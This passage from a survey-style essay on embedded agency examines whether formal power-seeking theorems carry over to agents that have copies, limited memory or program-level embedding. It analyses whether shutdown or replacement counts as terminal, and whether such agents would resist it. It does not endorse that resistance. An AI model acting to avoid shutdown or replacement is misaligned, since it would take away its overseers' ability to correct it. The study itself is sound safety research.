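An environment much larger than the agent can contain copies of it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) write in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that defection is the rational choice in classical game theory, but an embedded agent can reason that its copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate.

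When an agent has copies, the number of options it has also depends on what it assumes they will do, and the layout of the environment does not determine which assumption is correct. Suppose two identical robots with the same goal can each go left to a dead end or right to a porch. A robot alone in the porch stays there for good, but two robots together can force the door and settle in the hall or the garden. If each robot assumes the other will go left, there is one lasting option on each side, and half of IID goals favour going right. If each assumes the other will do whatever it does, there are two lasting options on the right, and two thirds of IID goals favour going right.

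Shutdown is also no longer simply a terminal state. If operators switch off one of two copies with the same goal about the world while the other is in the hall, the average value attainable for that goal is still 2/3, the POWER of the hall, rather than the 1/2 of a dead end. If the goal concerns only what the switched-off copy itself goes on to do, the figure is 1/2. A program that operators save to disk and restart a week later has not entered a state it can never leave, either. A theorem about shutdown would need a rule for which later machines, if any, count as the same agent. The MDP theorems need no such rule because they assume that the agent never changes.

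### Formal models of embedded agents

Meulemans and colleagues model an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, and it updates their probabilities as it gathers evidence. If its hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, even when the future differs from the past. The model therefore does not assume that the dynamics are fixed or depend only on the present state. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that such agents come close to an equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response given its own beliefs about itself and the others. These results concern learning and equilibrium, not how many goals favour each action.

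The condition about the true universe is hard to satisfy because an embedded agent is part of the universe that its hypotheses must describe. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets an idealised agent consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, regard an earlier agent of this kind as an excellent approach to embeddedness. But they warn that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat its own self-improvement.

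Wyeth and Hutter also study a simpler variant of AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations together as one sequence. They prove that it can fail to learn an environment that returns each action as the next observation. For some infinite sequences of actions, it never converges to certainty about this rule. A standard correction that makes its predicted probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment. The failure requires actions chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce them. If they did, the agent might fail to learn what its own actions do, which the power-seeking theorems assume it knows.

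They also describe a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they think it may assume too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

Lewandowski and colleagues make the most direct link to the earlier sections. They consider environments that can run any computation and in which each small part changes only in response to its neighbours, such as the grid of on/off cells in Conway's Game of Life. An embedded agent is a program running in a finite region of such an environment. They prove that if everything bordering the program's memory counts as its input, the program is equivalent to a policy with memory, and its surroundings form a POMDP with infinitely many states. An edit to the memory then also counts as input, because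 it has to cross that border.

This turns embeddedness into partial observability and an infinite state space, but it does not give the program a free choice, since its code and inputs determine everything it does. A modeller can restore a choice by treating as options the programs that a designer could have put in the region. Abel and colleagues also define the reinforcement learning problem from the designer's viewpoint. Each program leads to one future, so if there are finitely many programs and outcomes, Theorem A.13 can compare the futures. The result would show which programs are best for most goals, but not that a program already running would resist replacement.

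An agent's memory affects this count. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of an embedded agent's memory limits its behaviour, so there are always input-output sequences it cannot produce. In the two-button version of the four-state graph, L leads to the dead end, R and then L to the hall, and R twice to the garden. A program with no sensors and only one internal state must press the same button every time, so it can reach the dead end or the garden but not the hall. Half of IID goals then favour going right. With a second internal state, the program can also reach the hall by pressing R once and L from then on, and the share rises to two thirds.

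Lewandowski and colleagues also propose interactivity as a measure of how well an embedded agent keeps adapting. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that could produce the agent's future behaviour from scratch, minus the length of the shortest program that could do so given its past behaviour. It is high when future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent maximising a practical version of the measure does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, in which agents observed only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained interactivity, while networks with a standard nonlinearity did not. Adding layers to the linear networks helped much more than widening them.

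They speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour that requires that level or less, including behaviour that maximises reward. If so, interactivity would be useful for many goals, as POWER is by definition. But an agent with one ordinary goal might need very little interactivity, and the conjecture does not imply that such an agent would avoid shutdown to preserve its ability to learn.
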